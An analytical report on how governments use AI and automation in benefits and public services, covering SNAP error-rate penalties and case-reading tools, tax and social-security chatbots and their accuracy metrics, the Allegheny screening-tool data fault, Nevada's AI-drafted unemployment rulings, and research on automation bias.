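|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | $0 |
| 6% to 8% | 5% | $150 million |
| 8% to 10% | 10% | $300 million |
| Over 10% | 15% | $450 million |

Michigan is roughly that size. Its error rate was 9.89% in 2025, and McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, puts the possible cost at $300 million. At $3 billion in benefits, another $3.3 million in errors would push the rate over 10% and add $150 million to the state's bill. Eliminating about $57 million in errors would bring the rate below 8% and save $150 million. A tool that costs a few million dollars may therefore seem worth buying even if it finds few errors.

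The formula covers only households that the state has approved. If an approved household gets $50 too little, the $50 counts as an error. If the state wrongly refuses an eligible household, the household gets nothing and the error rate doesn't change. Suppose a state pays $180,000 a month to 900 households, with $10,000 of errors. It also has 100 doubtful applications worth $200 each, 80 from eligible households and 20 from ineligible ones.

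| | Approve all 100 | Refuse all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits issued | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Errors counted | $14,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment error rate | 7% | 5.6% |
| State's share of the cost | $10,000 | $0 |
| Benefits that eligible households lose | $0 | $16,000 |

By refusing everyone, the state makes four times as many wrong decisions about these applications and escapes the penalty.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals. Reviewers check a sample of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits, as Michigan's *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews* explains. FRAC (2026) gave the national rate for fiscal year 2024 as 43.81%, and Georgia's as 82.3%. FRAC overstates the problem by treating these figures as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly turned away. The sample leaves out people whom the state approved, and a procedural mistake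 such as a faulty notice can count as an error even if the person did not qualify. The measure also misses some people, because reviewers count a refusal as correct if the applicant could not get through on the phone for her interview.

USDA requires a corrective plan from states whose rate on this second measure is above the national average. It also paid bonuses for good performance, including low rates of wrongful refusal, until Congress abolished them in 2018. The new penalty in the 2025 law applies only to payment errors.

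The penalty seems to be changing what states do. The libertarian Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* reports that 38 states and the District of Columbia have lower preliminary error rates for fiscal year 2026 than for 2025, and argues that Congress should keep the deadline. Arizona's rate fell from 10.80% to 6.48%. Cato credits extra funding, easier online submission of documents and continuous checks of recipients' income against employers' wage data.

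Arizona also lost half its SNAP recipients, nearly 500,000 people. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions* describes Michelle Flowers, a mother of four in Phoenix who needed eight months to get her benefits reinstated. The penalty can't explain the whole drop, since the state had cut staff and the same law had tightened eligibility. Better checking and wrongful refusals can both lower the payment error rate, so the improvement in Arizona's rate doesn't show which one caused it.

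Congress may postpone the penalty. The Senate committee's version of the farm bill would delay it by a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat wants a delay of at least two years, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'*.

### The AI case readers

Four states have bought or budgeted for software that looks for errors in SNAP cases. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* collects most of the public information about them, largely from an investigation by Proof News.

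| State | Vendor | Cost | Task | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Google (Vertex AI platform) | Not separately reported | Reads cases before approval | Over $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | SAS | About $1 million | Scores current cases every month | $130,000 in monthly overpayments |
| West Virginia | SAS | Nearly $900,000 | Same product as Nevada | Due to be fully running in early 2027 |
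| Florida | Not named | $4 million budgeted | Finds errors with machine learning | None reported |

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that staff still make the decisions, as the law requires. Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules. It looks for inconsistencies before an eligibility specialist approves a case, so a mistaken flag can delay a family's first payment. Nevada's tool ranks existing cases by the likelihood of an error and the money at risk, and caseworkers investigate the highest-ranked ones. A mistaken flag there mostly wastes a caseworker's time, if payments continue during the check.

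SAS (2026), a data analytics company, announced Nevada's figure of $130,000 a month in overpayments after the first two months. It gave no figures for wrongful flags or underpayments. Nevada says the tool has not led to any wrongful denial or delay. SAS also puts the state's possible penalty at $52 million. If that is 5% of the benefits Nevada issues, the state issues about $1.04 billion a year, and the overpayments come to about 0.15% of benefits. A state official hopes that the tool and continuous income checks will together lower the error rate by up to two percentage points. Judging by these early results, the tool would contribute little of that.

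Florida had an error rate of 12.97% and was due to choose a vendor by 1 September 2026, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). Seven members of Congress wrote to the state in August that AI for this purpose was "new and relatively unproven". States with error rates above 13.3% can postpone the penalty by up to two years, so Florida might have had more time if its rate had been slightly higher.

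New York City has a similar tool. Stratman reports in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* that it looks for mismatched calculations before a worker processes the case. The city developed the tool with the consulting firm McKinsey and plans to bring the work in-house, which would avoid the dependence on a contractor that Medicaid agencies have struggled with.

All four states' tools appear to need USDA's approval, because they flag files for extra review and at least some of them use machine learning. In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan asked the state for its application to USDA or its reasons for deciding it did not need one (*Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). It also requested test results, error rates for applicants with limited English, and the procedures for staff who review a flag, including whether they see the tool's reasoning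 or only its output. Michigan had earlier told States Newsroom that its own technology department had approved the tools it uses, which is a different approval from the one in the memo. SAS's announcement about Nevada does not mention federal approval either.

### Michigan's $150,000

David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that MiCARA had done 17,500 case reads in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* quotes him as saying that, in about 1,500 reads, it had caught more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors". That is about $100 a read. Blake ties the $150,000 to all 17,500 reads, which would be less than $9 a read. Michigan Public's account is closer to the testimony, so $100 is probably right.

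Whether $100 is a lot depends on how much error an ordinary file contains. Michigan has about 1.4 million SNAP recipients. If it issues $3 billion a year, the average recipient gets about $179 a month, and at an error rate of 9.89%, about $18 of that is wrong. For a household of two, the error is about $35 a month, or $106 over three months. If Knezek's figure covers errors that would have lasted three months or more, an accurate reader could have found as much in files picked at random. If it covers a single month, the tool found about three times the average. It is unclear from the published testimony which period the figure covers.

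The $150,000 in "potential" errors also doesn't show how many errors staff confirmed when they checked. Suppose the 1,500 reads produced 300 flags worth $500 each. If staff confirmed 80% of them, the tool found $120,000 in real errors and wrongly flagged 60 households. If they confirmed 20%, it found $30,000 and wrongly flagged 240. Michigan could report $150,000 in potential errors either way. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly, and the $150,000 figure does not separate overpayments from underpayments.

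A wrongful flag can lead to a request for another payslip, which takes the family time to answer and can end in a refusal for missing paperwork. The payment error rate would not include that refusal.

Knezek also said the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although his department's explainer says that most payment errors are unintentional. After MiDAS, Michigan has reason to be careful about using software to look for fraud. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that fraud is rare, so developers lack good data for building tools to detect it. She wants the results reviewed by people who know the system's limits well enough not to defer to it.

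### Whether staff could read the files

Knezek's better argument is that the department can review only a small number of cases by hand. Reviewing more would help recipients as well as the budget. A household that gets too much has to repay it, even when the agency made the mistake, usually through smaller benefits in later months. If a correct flag stops the error before the first payment, the family avoids that debt.

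Human staff could do this much reading. If a careful read takes an hour, 17,500 reads in three months would occupy about 39 full-time employees. Indiana funded 65 positions for a central team that reviews cases before the state authorises benefits. On the same assumption, that team could read about 29,000 files in three months, well above what Michigan's tool did. Cato reports that Indiana's error rate fell from 9.77% to a preliminary 6.06%, but the drop can't be attributed to the team alone because the state also added alerts to its eligibility system for common sources of error.

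At $80,000 a post, a team of 65 would cost $5.2 million a year. Michigan is already spending $37.5 million to bring its error rate down, so it could probably afford one. Finding and training the people would be harder than paying for them. Since October 2026, states have had to pay 75% of SNAP's administrative costs, up from 50%, so each post costs a state $60,000 instead of $40,000.

Software could still make such a team more productive by choosing which files the staff read. Even a tool that is often wrong would help if the files it picked contained clearly more errors than a random selection and staff checked each flag before asking the family for anything. Michigan may have such a tool, but it hasn't published the figures that would show whether it does. The state could collect them by recording what staff conclude about each flag and having them read some unflagged files too.

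### Tools that answer the caseworker's questions

Another use of AI is to help caseworkers with the rules while they handle the individual files themselves. In May 2026, Code for America, a nonprofit that works on public services, announced the SNAP Policy Navigator, which it is developing with the AI company Anthropic (Code for America, 2026). The tool connects Anthropic's model Claude to federal, state and county SNAP policies. A caseworker can ask, for example, how a change in income affects a client's benefits. According to GovExec (2026), the tool answers in plain language, cites its sources and suggests next steps, but leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworker.

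A caseworker can catch such a tool's mistakes more easily than a wrongful flag, because she asked the question, has the client's file open and can look up the cited rule. The tool can also help a family get benefits, for instance by pointing out a deduction the caseworker had overlooked. A case reader set up to lower the payment error rate is less likely to look for people the state wrongly refused.

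Many caseworkers could receive the same wrong answer and apply it to everyone who asks. SNAP's rules changed a great deal after July 2025, and an answer based on an old county manual could look just as authoritative as a correct one. Citations help only if caseworkers open them, and caseworkers with a full queue may not. Nava's similar chatbot did well in its pilot, but the announcement of the Policy Navigator came before any pilot and contains no results.

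Read literally, USDA's memo would require approval for this tool too, because it covers any use of AI not on the list. USDA also requires approval for human contractors to answer households' questions about SNAP policy, reasoning that the answers take real knowledge of the rules.

Code for America and Anthropic also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients. A tool that reads a payslip and reports problems would do much the same job as MiCARA, and a state would need to know how often the tool was wrong.

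## Chatbots that answer the public in Canada and the United States

Members of the public who ask a government chatbot a question usually know less about the rules than a caseworker, who can look up the rule an AI policy tool cites if she doubts its answer. No official sees the chatbot's answer before the person acts on it. These chatbots mostly give information and don't decide cases, but a wrong answer can still lead someone to file an incorrect tax return or break the law.

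### How Canadian auditors tested phone staff and a chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency collects taxes and pays benefits such as the Canada Child Benefit. Its contact centres received more than 32 million calls in the year to March 2025, and staff answered about 10 million of them. The agency had also offered a chatbot called Charlie on its website since 2020. Charlie was rule-based and took its answers from prepared scripts, as Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* explains.

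Between February and May 2025, staff of the Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament, phoned the contact centres 167 times and asked up to five general questions per call. They also marked the answers in 153 recorded calls from the public, 51 on each of three subjects. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives these shares of accurate answers:

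| Subject | Auditors' own calls | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The auditors asked Charlie only six questions, two on each subject, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly. Lethbridge News Now quotes Auditor General Karen Hogan as saying that Charlie's 33% score was "a little more accurate" than asking an employee about personal taxes.

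Hogan compared Charlie's result on three subjects with the phone staff's result on their worst one. On an equal mix of the three, the staff would have scored about 42%, slightly better than Charlie. Six questions are too few to show which was more accurate. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie had trouble with business questions because it contained only general information on personal income tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*).

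### Why the human score matters to both sides

Callers who chose to speak to an employee waited 31 minutes on average. Vendors selling chatbots to tax agencies can fairly point out that employees then answered only 17% of general questions about personal tax correctly. A chatbot that answered four out of five such questions correctly would be a large improvement.

General questions make up only about a fifth of the calls that staff answer. The rest are about the caller's own file, such as the progress of a benefit application, and Charlie could not handle those. If 80% of individual tax calls are about the caller's file and staff answer them accurately 93% of the time, and the other 20% are general questions that they answer accurately 50% of the time, their overall accuracy rate is about 84%. Using the auditors' figure of 17% instead of 50% lowers it to about 78%.

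The 17% and 50% figures differ partly because the auditors asked only about tax, while the general questions in the recordings included simple ones, such as how to contact another part of the agency. The 50% figure is also rough, because it rests on about ten calls if a fifth of the 51 recordings on individual taxes were general.

The agency's management may explain much of the poor result. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an employee's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and finishing calls quickly counted for 45%. An employee who took time to look up the right answer could therefore get a lower score. Hogan blamed a lack of tools and the low priority that the agency gave to accurate answers, both of which the agency could fix without a chatbot.

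Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in digital technologies, told the Canadian Press that the agency should find out why its staff get answers wrong before it launches major AI projects. He reasoned that chatbots depend on accurate data from human agents. A chatbot that draws on published web pages depends less on such data, although an unclear page can lead both employees and chatbots to give wrong answers.

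The agency accepted the audit but described its sample of 167 calls as small. The agency's own reviewers had listened to more than 130,000 calls that year and scored accuracy at 94%, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's briefing notes for the hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The auditors had checked 51 of these reviews and found that the reviewers missed errors. The reviewers had rated every sampled call about business taxes accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer had passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the other answers were wrong. In at least one case, a reviewer spotted misinformation but nobody corrected it.

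The Canada Revenue Agency's *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* (2026) now puts the accuracy of staff answers at 94% for general questions and 92% overall. Training may have improved the answers, but the agency still grades its own staff. A fair comparison of people and software would require outside experts to grade both on the same questions, for example in a shadow test.

### The generative version of Charlie

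In 2025 the agency began testing a generative chatbot, which writes its answers with a language model. That November it expanded the chatbot's source material from about 6,000 of the agency's web pages to more than 18,000. The auditors' score of two out of six was for the older, scripted chatbot, Charlie, although some news reports have applied it to the new one.

The new chatbot has an accuracy target of 90%. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that the chatbot reached approximately 90% in tests before release. The agency told Parliament that it could not determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. Experts could get a good estimate with much less work by marking a random sample. If they found 90% of 1,000 answers correct, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

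An outside check would be useful because the agency once set a 70% accuracy threshold for the scripted version of Charlie, far above the accuracy the auditors found on their six questions. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) says that the generative chatbot let users find answers to more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. The announcement gives no accuracy figure, but at 90% accuracy, about 66,000 of those answers would have been wrong.

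The two chatbots together have cost about C$18 million since the 2018–19 financial year, including C$13.67 million for salaries and C$3.21 million for IT consultants. By December 2025, people had asked them more than 18 million questions, so each question cost about C$1. That is cheap if most answers were right, but if only a third were, each correct answer cost about C$3.

The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reports from internal records that 36.4% of users who gave feedback were satisfied. The chatbot had directed people to obsolete forms and wrongly told them they could still change their direct deposit details by phone. Many users had expected it to solve their problem and asked for a live employee instead. People with a complaint may be more likely to leave feedback, and the figure comes from a report dated 29 October, shortly before the expansion to 18,000 pages.

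User ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. A separate federal team has tested a chatbot called AI Answers, which searches government websites and writes a short reply with a link. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7% over three trials, while the share of positive feedback fell from 88% to 65%. The last trial covered harder topics, which may explain the drop. In the second trial, experts marked the answers to 994 of the 2,866 questions and classed 95% as accurate, but only 80.5% as fully correct and useful. They also found faults in the government's own pages, such as outdated instructions for submitting forms. The tax agency could mark a sample of its chatbot's answers in the same way.

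In its briefing notes, the agency also wrote that chatbot sessions "eliminate phone calls that might have otherwise occurred". Calls fell from about 200,000 each weekday in the 2025 tax season to about 120,000 a day in 2026, a drop of more than 4 million over the season. The chatbot held about 445,000 sessions that season, so it could account for only about a tenth of the drop even if every session had replaced a call. The agency had also hired or kept well over a thousand phone staff, which probably explains more of the fall because people who get through the first time don't need to redial.

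A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer may have to pay for the mistake. The agency's head has maintained that the agency is not liable for losses from incorrect information its staff provide. The agency can cancel penalties and interest caused by its own errors, but the taxpayer has to ask, and it decides case by case.

### What the IRS counted

The IRS has used a scripted chatbot since December 2021 to answer people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Taxpayers can ask to chat with an employee after the automated part. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined this service in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) and found the service's performance data unreliable.

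One report showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed at most three. A likely cause is that employees left finished chats open and the system kept counting them for up to four hours. By December 2025, the IRS and its vendor had not established the cause. The records for 2023 and 2024 also contained 22,628 more resolution codes than chats because some employees entered several codes for one chat, though others entered none.

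The codes were themselves a loose measure of success. An employee closed a chat as "resolved or deflected" either when the taxpayer had an answer or when the employee had referred her to another part of the IRS. Taxpayers who left before an employee joined did not count at all. TIGTA added them back in:

| How the chat ended, February 2023 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 |
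| Taxpayer left before an employee joined | 136,838 |
| Disconnected | 127,288 |
| Employee told the taxpayer to phone | 81,377 |

Of all these chats, 46% were resolved. The IRS leaves out the people who gave up, which raises the share to 58%. Neither percentage is precise, given the faulty codes, but the 12-point difference comes entirely from whether those people are counted. The number who gave up also tripled, from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024, and the IRS's method hides that increase.

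All these figures describe chats in which the taxpayer had asked for an employee. The IRS had almost no data on people who used only the automated part. The chatbot asked them two questions about whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but IRS officials told the auditors that they did not collect or review the answers. Even so, an internal IRS document credited chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines, and in June 2025 the agency made the live chat service permanent.

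TIGTA tested the chatbot in March 2025. Of 206 paths through its menus, 29 led to a response that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a form without instructions. The search box, which Spanish speakers didn't have, performed much worse. The chatbot failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of 53 terms (83%), and in some cases it displayed programming code. The auditors chose the terms, so this figure doesn't measure how often searches fail for ordinary users. But one of the unrecognised terms was "Debit Card", a common way of paying that a tax agency's chatbot should recognise.

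The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had repaired the links and responses. A modern language model would handle the wording of questions far better than this scripted chatbot, but it would not correct the records, and the IRS would have no reliable baseline for judging whether a new chatbot was an improvement. The agency's AI strategy has been on hold since the staff and leadership changes of 2025.

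### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. Five months later the technology news outlet The Markup (2024) asked the chatbot whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance. It answered that they did not, which is wrong in New York.

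The reporters, working with the local newsroom THE CITY, found more unlawful advice. The chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. The reporters chose questions to probe for errors and published no overall error rate, so their tests don't show how often ordinary users received bad advice. But these were basic questions for a business owner, and the city could have checked the answers before launch.

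Offenhartz (2024) wrote in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city's chatbot was still online days after the first report. Mayor Eric Adams said the city was identifying the problems and would fix them. Officials improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. Business owners had been told to use the chatbot for that kind of information, so the warning left them to check its answers themselves.

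Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000 to build, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. It had been online for more than two years, and the reporters' findings had been public for almost all of that time.

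These errors posed the greatest risk to people other than the chatbot's users. A landlord who reads that he may turn away tenants with housing vouchers has little reason to complain about the answer or ask again, and the tenant he rejects never sees the conversation. User ratings and counts of repeat enquiries would probably miss such an error.

### Social Security's automated phone service

The Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits to tens of millions of Americans. Since August 2024 its national phone number has run on a new platform, which includes a chatbot that talks with callers and answers 74 common questions. Other automated options let callers check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card.

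Some callers have questions that the chatbot was not built to answer. KFF Health News reports that John McGing, a former employee of the agency, phoned on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The chatbot kept repeating answers to generic questions, and pressing keys did nothing. McGing reached an employee only after the chatbot seemed to malfunction.

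The SSA Office of the Inspector General, an independent auditor within the government, reviewed the agency's phone figures after Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned them. Its report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million, employees handled 33 million, and about 25 million callers received no service. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before.

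Part of the 2025 figure may be a counting error. Until April 2025 the agency counted each response from the automated menu as a call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office was counted twice. The agency has corrected the method.

The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate, and the Social Security Administration (2025) cited this as proof of better service. The auditors had recalculated the figures from the phone system's data but had not checked whether callers received correct answers. The agency surveys callers after they speak to an employee, and 87% of those who responded in 2025 said the first contact had resolved their issue. It offers no such survey to people who deal only with the automated service, though they can leave feedback on its website.

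By the agency's measure, the average wait fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 minutes in September, but that average counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September, people who accepted a callback waited about an hour for it, and those who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes. Both waits were much shorter than in January, so the service did get faster, but the chatbot was only one possible cause. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national number, and the average wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month.

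### What a resolution rate leaves out

In January 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that 90% of calls were "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". By June the figure was nearly 74%, according to the agency's *SSA Testimony FY 2027 Budget* (2026). Both figures include callbacks, in which the platform only holds the caller's place in the queue and an employee then phones and does the work. Neither figure is therefore the share of calls that technology settled by itself.

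According to audited data for the year to September 2025, the agency received 93.5 million calls and served 67.8 million callers. Automation handled 34.7 million calls, and employees handled another 23.8 million through callbacks.

| What counts as resolved | As a share of callers served | As a share of calls received |
|---|---|---|
| Automated service only | 51% | 37% |
| Automated service and staff callbacks | 86% | 63% |

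All four percentages describe the same year and the same phone line. The 86% is close to the 90% that the agency announced a few months later, which suggests that the agency used a similar calculation, though its announcement covers a later period.

A resolution rate is the share of enquiries that an agency or vendor counts, by its own definition, as settled without a human. The usual shortcut is to count every call that ends before it reaches an employee, but callers also hang up because they are frustrated, have misunderstood the answer or have to go.

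Suppose 100 people phone an agency. Sixty of the calls end without involving an employee, and the agency reports a resolution rate of 60%. Later in the week, 20 of those 60 people call back about the same problem.

calls settled without a human ≤ 60 − 20 = 40

The true rate is therefore at most 40%. It could be lower, because some of the other 40 callers may have given up, visited an office or asked a relative. Others may have accepted a wrong answer, like the New York landlord. If all 40 accepted the answers they got and 10% of those answers were wrong, the automated service correctly settled 36 of the original 100 calls.

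Repeat calls don't necessarily lower the reported rate either. If 60% of the 20 repeat calls also end without an employee, the agency counts 72 of 120 calls as resolved. The rate is still 60%, but the agency has counted 12 more supposed successes because the service failed people the first time.

Counting people instead of calls removes some of this distortion. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) states that its 25 to 32 million calls a year come from about 16 to 17 million callers, and the agency now reports the share of unique callers who reach an employee. It could also report how many people phone within a week of using the chatbot where it can match the two contacts, which is not possible for anonymous sessions on a public web page.

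Asking users is another option. In the second trial of AI Answers, 77% of the feedback was positive, and 21% of users who found the answer helpful said it had saved them a call or a visit. That is about 16 calls or visits saved for every 100 people who gave feedback. The true number could be higher, because some satisfied users may have skipped the follow-up question, but 16 per 100 is far below one call saved per session.

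## Whether staff catch the machine's errors

Nobody checks a public chatbot's answer before a taxpayer or landlord acts on it. When a decision can stop someone's income or send an investigator to their home, agencies usually promise that an employee will review the software's output. That helps only if the employee notices when the output is wrong. Agencies seldom know how often employees catch errors, because they don't know which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to measure this in real cases.

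### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide which hotline reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive model that scores a family's risk from 1 to 20. For each child in a report, the tool estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home and the chance that somebody will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that any child gets on either prediction. If a removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

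Errors in the tool's inputs came to light some time after the launch. Database queries were returning zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores on the screen were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, covering the 19 months before the launch and the 17 months after. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since the screeners had no choice about those.

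The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the others. Among reports that the tool would have labelled mandatory if its data had been correct, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also often went against the tool's recommendation, and did so more often when the tool was wrong.

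| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the score was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Any mandatory label | 66% |
| A mandatory label that appeared only because of the fault | 57% |

The visits to families are better evidence of whether a screener was right than agreement with a recalculated score, which is still only a prediction. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those that the tool had scored too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

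Unlike the model, the screeners had heard the caller. They could also open the county's records, which showed the family's correct history even while the faulty queries were sending the model zeros. They had learned to judge these reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they could not separate the causes because they were studying past decisions rather than running an experiment.

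Screeners were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families given the mandatory label only because of the fault, against 71% of those labelled correctly. This difference shows some ability to tell the two groups apart, but screeners still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed to that.

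The screeners also seem to have corrected individual decisions without discovering the fault. The tool showed them only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to check the original records. An agency could get some of the benefit without that risk by collecting cases where staff disagree with a score and having a programmer look for a pattern.

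### AI-drafted rulings in Nevada

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation wants software to draft entire decisions, whereas Allegheny's tool gave staff a number to weigh. When someone appeals a ruling on unemployment benefits, an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and issues a written decision. Under the new process, a Google system reads the transcript and documents, searches a database of state law and past appeals, and drafts the decision, which the referee then signs or revises. If the referee disagrees with the draft, the department investigates why, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

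State officials approved the contract in August 2024. Gizmodo put its cost at $1 million, and *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) put it at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026 the project's total price was $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The contract requires 90% of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. The state wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher.

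Officials have given three figures for the time savings. The earliest comes from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Carl Stanfield, the IT chief at Nevada DETR, gave another in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and the department gave a third in its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025).

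| Date | What officials said |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The average case takes three hours, and the AI can rule within five minutes |
| May 2025 | The AI drafts in two minutes and the referee checks for three to five |
| 2025 award entry | Turnaround time is down by up to 75% |
| March 2026 | The AI takes five minutes, and human review can add 10 to 30 |

Cutting an appeal from three hours to five minutes would make the work 36 times faster. A 75% cut would make it four times faster and leave 45 minutes. The latest figures imply 15 to 35 minutes a case, which is still a large saving on a three-hour appeal. But the department says some appeals take only 10 minutes without AI, and those would take longer with it.

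In May 2025 Stanfield spoke as if referees were already using the tool. Ten months later the department was still testing it on old appeals and expected to start using it within weeks. The 2025 figures therefore probably came from tests. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

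StateScoop's *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims* gives an even more optimistic account. In it, the state's chief information officer said an AI tool at the same department was 99.99% accurate and made the work 30 times faster. He was talking about screening claims, so he may have meant a different system. If he meant this one, it is hard to see why the department spent another year working on its accuracy.

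Stanfield also credited the project with nearly clearing the backlog of appeals. There were more than 40,000 in 2023, but Sewell told Gizmodo in September 2024 that fewer than 5,000 were left. The tool was then still months from its planned launch, so most of the reduction must have come from something else.

The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, later described the tool as rolled out but gave no results from live cases. Driscoll mainly worries that referees who often reject drafts will know they are slowing down a process designed for speed. The department's plan to investigate disagreements could add to the pressure to accept drafts, although it is also a sensible way to find faults in the software. Allegheny's screeners ignored a mandatory label in about a third of cases, even though they needed permission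 to do so.

Nevada's referees share one of the advantages that Allegheny's screeners had. The referees hold the hearing themselves, so they can compare the draft with what they remember. But a hearing can last five hours. A referee with 30 minutes to review the draft can check the points she remembers, but she doesn't have time to reread the transcript to find what the draft left out.

An error that the referee misses would be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court reviewing an appeal cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a draft containing an invented fact, the claimant may not be able to get it corrected in court.

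### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. The analysis covered easy items, which people could probably have got right without help, so following bad advice on them is a reasonable sign of bias. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, don't overlap.

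Both groups resisted bad advice most of the time, and the cadets were less than half as likely as the other group to accept it. The cadets' results may not hold for caseworkers, though, because a short experiment differs from reviewing 200 files in a week.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Many government systems make approval much easier than disagreement. A referee can sign Nevada's draft as it stands, but has to revise it if she thinks it is wrong.

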